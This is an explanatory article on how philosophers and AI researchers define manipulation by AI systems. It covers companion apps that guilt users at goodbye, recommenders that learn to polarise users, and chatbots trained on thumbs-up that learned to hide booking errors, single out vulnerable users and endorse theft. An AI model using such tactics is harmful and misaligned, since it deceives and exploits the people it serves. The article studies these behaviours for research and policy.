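# Formal definitions of manipulation by AI systems

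## What manipulation usually means, and why machines complicate it

Manipulation is a form of influence that differs from both giving a person reasons and coercing them. Philosophers have mostly studied it as something people do to one another, in medicine, advertising, politics and private life. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now want an account that also fits software, chiefly recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees next, and chatbots built on language models, which generate text. With an exact definition, developers could test a system for manipulation or train it not to manipulate, and legislators would know what to prohibit. No proposed definition is generally accepted. Most combine a few conditions, for instance that the system's training favours changing the person, that the person does not notice the influence, or that it leaves them worse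 off.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how AI companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write the user's side of four exchanges, and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps and sorted them by hand. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. Some pleaded, some complained that the user was leaving too early, some hinted at a piece of news, and in some the character grabbed the user by the arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness tool run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

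The tactics keep people talking, at least for a minute or two. In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. People whom the chatbot wished a peaceful day stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those whose reply began "I exist solely for you, remember?" stayed 42 seconds. Curiosity accounted for the effect of the teasing reply, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages under every tactic, but enjoyment did not account for the difference. Participants were paid to spend 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot, which is a poor model of talking to the same companion for months, so the size of these effects among regular users remains unknown.

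De Freitas and colleagues call the pleading reply manipulation because it stirs a specific emotion, arrives after the user has announced that they are leaving, and exploits emotional vulnerability to override that decision. Plenty of companion behaviour fits this description only in part. In the interview study *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one participant recalled that when he left for school, his companion would tell him to enjoy his day and to report back that night. The remark may well bring him back to the app, but a parent might also say it. A definition of manipulation has to classify both the pleading farewell and the friendly one, and justify the classification.

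### Between persuasion and coercion

Most accounts explain manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion and coercion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as offering someone relevant facts and sound reasons, which succeeds only if the evidence survives that person's scrutiny. The philosopher Allen Wood, cited in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), defines coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. The target (the person whose beliefs, preferences, emotions or choices are at stake) may still reason perfectly well under coercion, since handing over a wallet at gunpoint is sensible. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves the target's options unchanged but corrupts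 the way the target chooses among them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) illustrates the middle ground with a running example. Tonya plans to do Y. Irving wants her to do X, has failed to convince her with reasons, and will not use force. The entry lists ten things he might try, including exaggerating the advantages of X and the drawbacks of Y, making Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y, and making it clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship if she does Y.

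Exaggeration is close to persuasion, since Irving is still talking about the merits of X and Y, and nobody would object if he described them accurately. The threat to end the friendship is close to coercion. It adds a bad consequence to choosing Y, and if that consequence were bad enough, Tonya would have only one acceptable choice left. Guilt, which the companion's plea appears meant to induce, is harder to classify. Whether a guilt appeal counts as manipulation may depend on facts outside the conversation. If Y is seriously immoral, guilt is a fitting response to wanting it, and Irving is perhaps only pointing that out. So a list of tactics, however long, cannot define manipulation.

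Defining manipulation as all influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion includes too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs may influence a smoker who learns nothing new from them, and a candidate who dresses up for an interview makes an impression that gives little evidence of how they usually look. Few people would call either manipulative. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss this problem as the demarcation problem, and add that philosophers do not understand persuasion and coercion very well either, so a definition that relies on those concepts is also unclear. Philosophers have therefore looked for a feature that manipulative influences share, and have mostly proposed that they bypass the target's reasoning, trick the target, or put pressure on them.

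### What counts as manipulation, and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry separates the question of which influences are manipulative (the identification question) from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). People conflate the two in everyday talk.

Suppose Tonya, a terrorist in custody, has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, her interrogator, plays on her guilt until she reveals where it is. It seems natural to say that he manipulated her and that he was right to. Anyone who defines manipulation as wrongful influence has to either deny that he manipulated her or say he acted wrongly.

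Wood argues for a neutral definition on the grounds that calling something manipulative should help explain what is wrong with it. When someone asks what is wrong with a companion app and hears that it manipulates its users, the answer should point to a fact about how the app affects people, which the listener can check and then weigh. If "manipulative" already means "wrongly influencing", the answer amounts to little more than "the app is wrong because it is wrong". Wood also describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security, and whom an audience might well applaud.

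People who call an influence manipulative usually mean to criticise it, so a neutral definition seems to miss part of what they mean. One compromise is to define manipulation by a feature that people have separate grounds to dislike, such as deception, without declaring every instance wrong. That leaves room for several answers to the evaluation question. One is that manipulation always counts against an action but can be outweighed, as it is by the lives saved in Irving's case. Another is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which disappears altogether in some settings, as with a feint in football. People who hold these two views can use the same definition and agree on which cases are manipulation.

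Work on AI does not always separate what manipulation is from how to evaluate it. Akbulut and colleagues use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably because they hold that the process always does some harm by failing to respect the target's deliberation, even when the result does not hurt the target. A reader can accept their description of the process without accepting that evaluation.

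### What changes when a machine does the influencing

The philosopher Marcia Baron points out that it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone by saying that one had not realised it. Most accounts accordingly require a manipulator who can form intentions. Jongepier and Klenk note that if software has no intentions, this requirement means it can only be the instrument of a human manipulator. This fits a company that instructs its chatbot to plead with departing users, but it fits less well when no one gave such an instruction or wanted the result, which is the situation Carroll and colleagues set out to analyse.

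That situation can arise with a recommender that shows a user one video after another. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as which video to show after a given viewing history. Its reward is the number it is trained to maximize, here the minutes the user spends watching. Its horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. With a horizon of one, only the minutes spent on the next video count. A horizon of a hundred also includes later viewing, so the recommender can choose a video for its effect on how long the user watches much later.

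A made-up example shows how much depends on the horizon. The recommender can keep offering stand-alone clips, which the user watches for 10 minutes each and which don't change their habits. Or it can offer a long series. The user watches only 6 minutes of the first episode, but it draws them in, and they watch 14 minutes of every later one. Over a horizon of *H* recommendations, the clips yield 10*H* minutes and the series yields 6 + 14(*H* − 1), or 14*H* − 8. At a horizon of one, the clips yield more, by 10 minutes to 6. At two, the choices tie at 20. From three onwards the series yields more, and its lead grows by 4 minutes with each further recommendation.

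Carroll and colleagues use the example of a lengthy video series that viewers may keep watching because of the time they have already put in (the sunk cost fallacy), not because they are interested. A training procedure that searches for the policy with the highest total reward will tend to settle on recommending the series, even if nobody at the company ever thought of hooking anyone. An astronomy course that starts slowly and leaves the user with a lasting love of the subject would earn the same reward. A definition of manipulation should presumably distinguish the two cases, which the reward does not.

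Chatbots can also learn to manipulate users in short conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users in conversations of one or two steps. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error that users could not see and disliked hearing about. It learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). In another setting, modelled on therapy, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful impulses. It learned to recognise those users and encourage their impulses, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

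No one had told the chatbot to do any of this. It started as a safety-trained model that behaved almost entirely well, and it learned the tactics because they raised its reward. Other language models played the users, and the researchers decided how easily those users could be won over, so the experiment is evidence that training can produce such tactics, but it does not measure how often training does so with real people. The chatbot's behavior is still hard to describe with the ordinary vocabulary of manipulation. There is a victim of sorts and a tactic that suits the victim's weakness, but no designer intended the tactic, and it is unclear whether the chatbot has any mental states that could count as intending it.

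### Five candidate conditions

Carroll and colleagues respond by identifying four axes along which definitions of manipulation can differ. An incentive exists when changing the target would raise the system's reward under its training setup, whether or not the system acts on that incentive. Intent is present when the system's behaviour reflects something like reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective, rather than accident. Covertness is how unaware the target is of the way the system is influencing them. Harm means that the influence leaves the target worse off, either in their interests or in their autonomy, the capacity to form beliefs and make choices through their own deliberation.

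Interference with reasoning is a fifth candidate. Carroll and colleagues treat it under covertness and harm, whereas Akbulut and colleagues make it central, holding that manipulation works by circumventing or degrading the target's capacity to reason. It deserves separate treatment because it can occur without covertness or harm. A guilt trip may openly distort a person's decision, and may even lead them to the option that serves them best.

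The five criteria give different results for the companion that exists solely for its user. Its maker earns money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so the company gains from longer conversations. An audit of replies cannot settle whether the model's training also rewarded them, nor can it settle intent. The plea itself is open, though the user may not realise that it serves to keep them on the app. The harm in a single instance is perhaps half a minute lost and some irritation. As for reasoning, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the reply works through unwarranted guilt and found that guilt explained none of the extra engagement, while annoyance explained part of it.

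Specialists have not settled which of these conditions should count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, says researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence. It reports that many experts define manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Akbulut and colleagues, writing a month later, define it by its effect on the target's reasoning. A user who sees exactly what the pleading companion is doing, but stays because the plea has clouded their judgement, has been manipulated under the second definition but arguably not under the first.

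## When training rewards a system for changing people

The incentive is the easiest of the five conditions for a developer to check before the system has any users, because it is part of the training setup. The usual tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give its rules in *Agent Incentives*. A decision node is a choice the system makes, such as which post to show. A structure node is a fact about the world, such as the user's opinions. A utility node is a quantity that training pushes the system to increase, such as clicks. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses, and any other arrow means that one thing affects another. Arrows never form a loop.

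In the recommender example, posts affect clicks in two ways. People find some posts more interesting than others, so the choice of post affects clicks directly. Posts can also change the user's opinions, which then affect clicks. The designers want the recommender to use the direct effect, and not to show polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable.

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* to capture the second route. The system has one on a variable *X* if controlling *X* is a means to more utility. The test compares the system's utility, *U*, with *U*(*X_d*), the utility it would get if its decision stayed the same but *X* took the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, the two have different expected values given what the system knows at the time.

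Suppose an inflammatory political post makes a calm user angry, and that angry users click on such posts 60% of the time and calm users 30%. A gardening post leaves the user calm and gets a click 40% of the time. The best policy is to show the political post, for an expected 0.6 clicks. If the recommender still showed the political post but the user stayed as calm as the gardening post would have left them, expected clicks would drop to 0.3, so the recommender has an incentive to control the user's mood. If calm users also clicked on political posts 60% of the time, keeping the user calm would make no difference to clicks and there would be no incentive, even though the post would still make people angry. The definition leaves out such side effects, however harmful they are.

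Nobody knows these numbers for a real platform, but Everitt and colleagues prove a result that depends only on the arrows. Some choice of numbers produces an incentive to control *X* if and only if a path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. Carroll and colleagues treat the path as the incentive itself, which is a convenient shorthand but overstates the theorem, because a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

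### From today's post to tomorrow's reward

Carroll and colleagues also adapt a multi-step version of the recommender diagram from work by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Today the recommender picks a post based on the user's state and earns some reward. The post also affects the user's state tomorrow, which affects tomorrow's reward. If training adds up both days' rewards, the diagram has a path from today's post, through the user's state, to a reward that counts in training. The recommender then has an incentive to leave the user in whatever state makes later rewards easier to get.

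Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, separate the clicks that a platform records from the interests behind them. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The platform's records for them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Interests therefore need a separate node in the causal diagram, with an arrow from earlier posts and an arrow to later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender raises its long-term reward by influencing the user's interests.

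Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated this with a recommender that made 30 recommendations in a row to one of five users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Drawing on research about social media, they assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a 75% chance. Their strong left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If ten right-wing posts were enough to raise this user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to 75%, those ten would get about one click and the twenty left-wing posts after them would get 15, for a total of about 16.

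The recommender learned such a strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their tastes, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing posts, and the second half showing left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom it had no way to polarise in the simulation, got centrist posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect in, so the simulation is not evidence of how real users react, but it does show how readily a learning algorithm finds such an effect. Repeated training runs kept arriving at the tampering strategy, even though a crude policy that showed random posts for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as much reward.

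### Incentives without manipulation, and the reverse

A recommender can have an incentive to tamper without acting on it. It may have too little data or capacity to find the tampering strategy, or its training may settle on a policy that is good but not optimal. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore call tampering "learnable" if the incentive exists. They say that a recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where posts could not change users' interests. This test is clear, but it requires training a second recommender in a world that exists only in simulation.

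An incentive to change people can also be welcome. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that picks the order of maths exercises to help students learn. Its training rewards it for changing what students believe about mathematics, and it would be useless if it left those beliefs unchanged. So even a system that reliably acts on its incentive to influence people is not necessarily manipulating anyone.

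A system can also manipulate people without an incentive to do so. A system with random initial settings could be extremely manipulative by chance, though this is very unlikely. More realistically, a language model could learn manipulation by predicting the next word of novels and web pages, many of which contain people manipulating each other. No reader takes part in this training, so the model's score doesn't depend on how its words affect anyone, but it can still write an expert guilt trip when a prompt calls for one.

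All this suggests leaving incentives out of the definition, at least if the definition is about what happens to people. Carroll and colleagues accept that incentives could be left out, but argue that they matter because they help predict what training will converge on. They expect a significant share of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice to arise from such incentives.

Developers can also change a system's incentives. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes, instead of the clicks it actually gets. The recommender then gets no extra reward for changing the user's opinions. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a user who develops an interest in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their original tastes.

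### Hidden incentives

An easier approach is to leave the incentive in place and use a training method that doesn't respond to it, such as one that optimizes only for the current click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave early evidence that this approach is fragile. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it will later receive. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users "hidden" if the learner would be no more likely than chance to learn that behaviour, even with unlimited training.

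One of their tests is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But a program trained only on the current round's points should defect, since it can no longer change its last move. Ordinary training by gradual adjustment produced defectors, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation then often took over, although the scoring had not changed, because programs that had cooperated earlier were receiving the extra points when the best copies were selected. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, ended up cooperating in three of five runs even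 without population-based training.

In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved predictions and also shifted users' interests more. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the game but not in the news simulation. Their results matter for any company that believes its recommender is safe because it trains on single clicks. Carroll and colleagues note that such a company also retrains and tunes its system over the years, and that keeping the versions that make the most money can favour long-term manipulation too.

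### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up

The experiment by Williams and colleagues is the most direct test of whether training produces manipulation when manipulation is rewarded. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. In each round, the chatbot talked to a batch of simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the top group and fewer like the bottom group, and repeated the process with the new version.

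Besides the booking and therapy settings, the study included one where users asked about politics and one where they wondered whether to try something risky, such as gambling or skipping their medication. In the last setting, the simulation gave users who went ahead a good experience, which could improve their later ratings. At first, the researchers made every simulated user susceptible to being won over by harmful behaviour. Such behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds and kept getting worse. The chatbot stopped mentioning the downsides of risky choices and agreed with political views however extreme. One simulated therapy user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it. The chatbot called her plan clever and told her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion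 parameters learned similar behaviour.

Williams and colleagues produced the therapy chatbot that singled out a vulnerable 2% of its users by training it with a mix of two types of user. "Gameable" users had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for validating their impulses. The others seemed independent and rewarded sensible advice. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would lose the second group's approval, so the highest reward goes to one that can tell the two groups apart.

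Describing some users as gullible could have revealed to the chatbot whom to target, so the researchers repeated the experiment with half the users gameable and only a favourite colour to distinguish them, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another variant, both types of user opened the conversation identically, and the chatbot had to work out which type it was talking to during the conversation. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

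The attempted fixes were disappointing. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before each update worked better, but unevenly. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking instead. The screening model failed to remove these conversations, although the researchers had told it that users could not see the error and that hiding errors was deception. In therapy and politics, screening removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

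In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll (2024) said that every mitigation the team tried had failed. This claim is slightly stronger than the paper's results. He also compared mitigation to whack-a-mole, because as long as the incentive remains, a subtler manipulative behaviour can take the place of one that is removed.

Standard tests might not have caught this. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have been wrongly reassured.

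### Do real users reward this?

The experiment's weak point is its simulated users. Williams and colleagues admit that a booking tool which always fails is unrealistic, as are risky choices that reliably lead to better ratings. Training against simulated users is now an established line of work, surveyed in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), and its problems are better known. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulators have quirks, such as agreeing with a chatbot's mistakes, and that a chatbot can learn to exploit them to win approval without completing the task. Some of what the chatbots in the experiment learned may therefore reflect what a language model approves of when it plays a person.

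Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of gameable users is enough, and there is now some evidence that real people give this sort of feedback. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Examples include Claude confirming someone's belief that they are being persecuted, or scripting their romantic messages word for word. In the feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up at above-average rates to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion. A model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes scored the worse reply higher. However, the study measured only the potential for distortion and mostly could not observe what happened to the users, and as Sharma and colleagues say, some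 people may simply want to defer to the chatbot.

Meta has tried such training on live users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart reaction, and then trained a chatbot on those predictions together with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave hearts the most weight got 28% more of them. The share of its replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. People tend to leave a heart as they sign off, so the training rewarded farewells.

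That is much milder than encouraging an addiction, and it is a reason not to treat the simulations as a forecast. But the safety score may have prevented worse behaviour, and an average over a million prompts is little evidence about a vulnerable 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where one would expect to find such users.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot already in use, concludes that predictions of user reactions are unsuitable as a direct training reward. One reason it gives is that thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers now use the predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies, which presumably weakens the incentive but does not remove it.

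### Who chooses the nodes

Whether a diagram shows a worrying path depends on which variables the person drawing it includes. Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a naive diagram that contains only the platform's records, the posts and the rewards, and every path in it looks like something the designers want. The path through the user's interests appears only when someone adds a node for them, although the recommender and its training are the same. A company could therefore avoid finding an incentive by leaving that node out.

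Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing what causes what, and that it cannot compare the strength of two incentives. It also works poorly when causal relationships change over time. For chatbots, it is also hard to decide what the nodes should be. If the diagram has a single node for the user's state of mind, teaching someone and flattering them take the same path. With separate nodes for belief, trust and mood, a designer could allow influence on one and rule it out on another, but these are not so neatly separated in people's minds. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no one had yet applied the diagrams to language models.

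They also raise the deeper problem of mismatched ontologies, or sets of basic categories for describing the world. "Belief" and "preference" are human categories, and a trained system may sort the world differently. Some cases are encouraging, such as game-playing programs with internal activity that tracks whether a flag has been captured. But a system's planning might change people's minds without looking like planning to do so, and translating between its categories and human ones may be infeasible.

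The favourite-colour experiment suggests how this could happen with a very simple category. The chatbot only had to associate red belongings with users who reward encouragement. An inspector searching its internals for a concept of gullibility, or for a plan to exploit it, might find neither, yet the chatbot would still give harmful advice to the users who liked red.

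## Intent in systems that may have no mind

Many definitions of manipulation require intent, mainly to separate systematic manipulation from accident. Suppose a recommender at the start of its training picks posts at random to learn how much reward each one brings. One evening it shows a user an alarming post that, without their noticing, puts them in a mood to keep scrolling. They stay up two hours longer than planned, and the extra scrolling earns the recommender a large reward. The influence was covert, harmful and rewarded, but it was accidental, because the recommender was just as likely to show the post to someone who would have found it dull.

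Ashton (2021), drawing on criminal law in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, doubts that a learning algorithm intends anything at this stage. It explores to find out what its actions do, so it can hardly be aiming at the results. Later in training, the recommender may show alarming posts every night to users like this one because such posts have earned more reward. A definition that requires intent is supposed to cover the later nights but not the first, even though the user lost just as much sleep on the first night.

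Carroll and colleagues treat a system as intending a behaviour if the system can be understood as planning how that behaviour will affect some objective. This avoids the question of whether the system believes or wants anything, but one still has to decide when a system can be understood in this way. Computer scientists and lawyers have proposed several tests.

### If the effect were guaranteed

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that a person intends an outcome of an action if they would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome. Their formal definition requires, first, that the agent had an alternative and that no alternative had higher expected utility. Second, the agent must have intended to affect a particular variable, which is the case if some alternative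 would become at least as good as the action once the variable were fixed at the value the action would give it. (Sometimes several variables must be fixed together, and the set must then be as small as possible.) Third, the outcome must be the best one for that variable among those the agent thought possible. Under this third condition, a surgeon whose cancer patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

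Consider again the recommender that chooses between a political post and a gardening post, but suppose training now counts the total minutes a user spends in the app over two days. The numbers are again invented. The political post gets 5 minutes today and the gardening post gets 6. But the political post leaves the user angry, and an angry user spends 10 minutes in the app tomorrow, while a calm user spends 6. The total is 15 minutes for the political post and 12 for the gardening post, so the recommender shows the political post.

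If the user were going to be angry tomorrow anyway, the gardening post would earn 16 minutes and the political post would still earn 15, so the recommender would do better to switch to the gardening post. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, it therefore intended to make the user angry. Suppose the political post also gives the user a bad night's sleep, which has no effect on viewing. If the bad night were guaranteed, the political post would still earn 15 minutes and the gardening post 12, so the recommender would have no reason to switch. It therefore did not intend the bad night.

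Ashton's definition of direct intent requires that the system had alternatives, that it could observe or infer the result, that it could foresee by its own estimate that the action might cause the result, and that it aimed at the result. The recommender meets the first condition because it could have shown the gardening post. Whether it meets the second and third depends on how it works. A recommender that predicts users' moods can foresee the anger, but one that has learned only that political posts are followed by longer viewing has no estimate of anger, so by Ashton's definition it may intend the viewing but not the anger. Many successful learning algorithms likewise never explicitly predict what their actions will lead to.

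The fourth condition is easier to meet than it looks, because Ashton counts a result as aimed at if the system could have done something else that it estimated was less likely to cause that result. A recommender that foresees the anger therefore aims at it, since the gardening post was available. If it also foresees the bad night, it aims at that too, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would treat the bad night as a side effect. Ashton defends this test as what courts do when they cannot observe someone's thoughts. If a man points a loaded gun at another's head and fires, the court infers what he meant to do. Ashton admits that a machine built to avoid every such result might do nothing useful, like a self-driving car that never leaves the garage.

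The law has a separate category, oblique intent, for side effects that the agent knew about. In a standard example, someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths are not part of the plan, but they are virtually certain if the bomb goes off, and English courts can treat oblique intent as sufficient for murder. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds the category to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. The category could matter a good deal for recommenders, which may harm people more often as a side effect than on purpose.

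Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their results depend on how someone models the situation. A modeller might add a variable for alertness, assuming that the political post raises both alertness and anger but that only the alertness keeps the user watching. The recommender then counts as intending the alertness, and the anger becomes a side effect. A company that wanted to deny intending to anger people could look for such a variable.

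The test also needs a utility function, which for a person describes what they want. The obvious candidate for a recommender is its training reward, but then the concept of intent may add little to that of incentive. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and prove that intent requires the same path in a causal diagram as an instrumental control incentive does.

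In an example from Ward and colleagues, a user prefers either comedy or drama, and the recommender knows which. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive, and the user watches anything that is addictive or matches their preference. Always matching the preference and always showing addictive content both earn the maximum reward. Intent depends on which of these policies the system follows and why, so a definition based only on the training setup, which is the same for both, cannot distinguish between them.

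### If the influence worked differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a test that doesn't require knowing the utility function in advance. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on an icy track chooses whether to go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, it had been going right because of the cheese. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not adapt if someone widens the pipe.

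We can do the same with the political post by supposing that it no longer makes the user angry and that everything else stays as it was. The user now spends 6 minutes in the app tomorrow whichever post they see today, so the political post yields 11 minutes and the gardening post still yields 12. If the recommender switches to gardening when trained in this altered world, it had been showing political posts because of the anger; otherwise, the anger was not the reason. The exploring recommender picks posts at random in both worlds, so by this test it was not showing political posts because of the anger. Like Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for tampering, this one is hard to run on real people, because nobody can switch off their anger.

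Most trained policies are frozen, so they carry on as before if the world changes. A thermostat does the same when someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept the awkward consequence that a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it, and that the same is true of a trained policy. On this view, the recommender running on a user's phone is generally not an agent, though the recommender and its training together may be.

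Chatbots complicate this because someone can simply tell them that something has changed. If a companion app's model reads that a user is unmoved by guilt and switches from pleading to hinting at a secret, it has adapted without retraining. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to encourage users who liked red would probably not adapt so easily. If the users who rewarded encouragement began to prefer blue, it would presumably keep encouraging the ones who liked red until someone retrained it. A single model might therefore adapt in one respect and not in another, so the test has to be run separately for each kind of influence.

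### Acting "as if"

Carroll and colleagues use their behavioural notion of intent to define manipulation. An AI system manipulates if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. This definition appears in the preprint's abstract and has its own section there, while the conference version focuses on the difficulty of including each of the four axes in a definition.

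Carroll and colleagues include "as if" in their definition to cover systems that have no incentive, such as an untrained recommender with random settings. They would call such a recommender manipulative if it happened to influence users covertly across many situations. They say the same of a lookup table, a fixed list that pairs each situation with an action, if it covertly influences everyone it interacts with in a wide range of situations. If the table influences one person in one situation and otherwise acts at random, they say it is probably not manipulative. They also allow for attempted manipulation, where a system plans to exploit a weakness that people turn out not to have.

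Ward and colleagues complain that the meaning of "as if" is unclear. Carroll and colleagues also recognise the difficulty, because for any behaviour one can invent an objective that gives 1 point for that behaviour and 0 for everything else, and the system will look as if it were pursuing that objective. They suggest counting only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. If a recommender's choices in a thousand situations all follow from the objective of keeping users angry, that one phrase replaces a list of a thousand choices. For the table that influenced one person once, the objective would have to single out that one case, so it would be about as complicated as the behaviour itself.

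Kenton and colleagues find two problems with an earlier definition of agents that also relies on compact description. When a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, a description of its behaviour is already as short as a description of any objective. Because the definition depends only on what a system actually does, it may also classify accidentally useful things, such as the rock in the pipe, as agents.

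The two approaches give different answers about the lookup table that influences everyone. The table acts as if it were pursuing an incentive, but it would never adapt, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' test unless something that does adapt wrote it. The better answer depends on the purpose of the question. The people the table influences have the same complaint whether or not it can adapt. A developer who wants to predict what will happen after blocking one form of influence needs to know whether the system, or the process that trains it, will find another.

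### The case for dropping intent

Kenton et al. (2021) define manipulation without requiring intent. Their definition requires instead that the target's response benefit the system and come about in one of a few ways, such as pressure. Tarsney (2024) points out in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that it is not obvious what benefits an AI system. For a parallel definition of deception, Kenton et al. had suggested judging benefit by either the training objective or the objectives that the system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations seems to reveal. Tarsney finds the first too narrow and thinks the second is nearly as hard to determine as the system's preferences.

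Tarsney would leave the system's mental states out of the definition. Philosophers disagree about whether current AI systems have any, and even if they agreed, it would be hard to identify a particular system's intentions. Substituting the developer's or user's intentions often doesn't work either. A political campaign might have a language model write personal messages to millions of voters without anyone on the staff knowing that some are misleading. Above all, the danger lies in the effect on people, so a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever mental states it has, if any.

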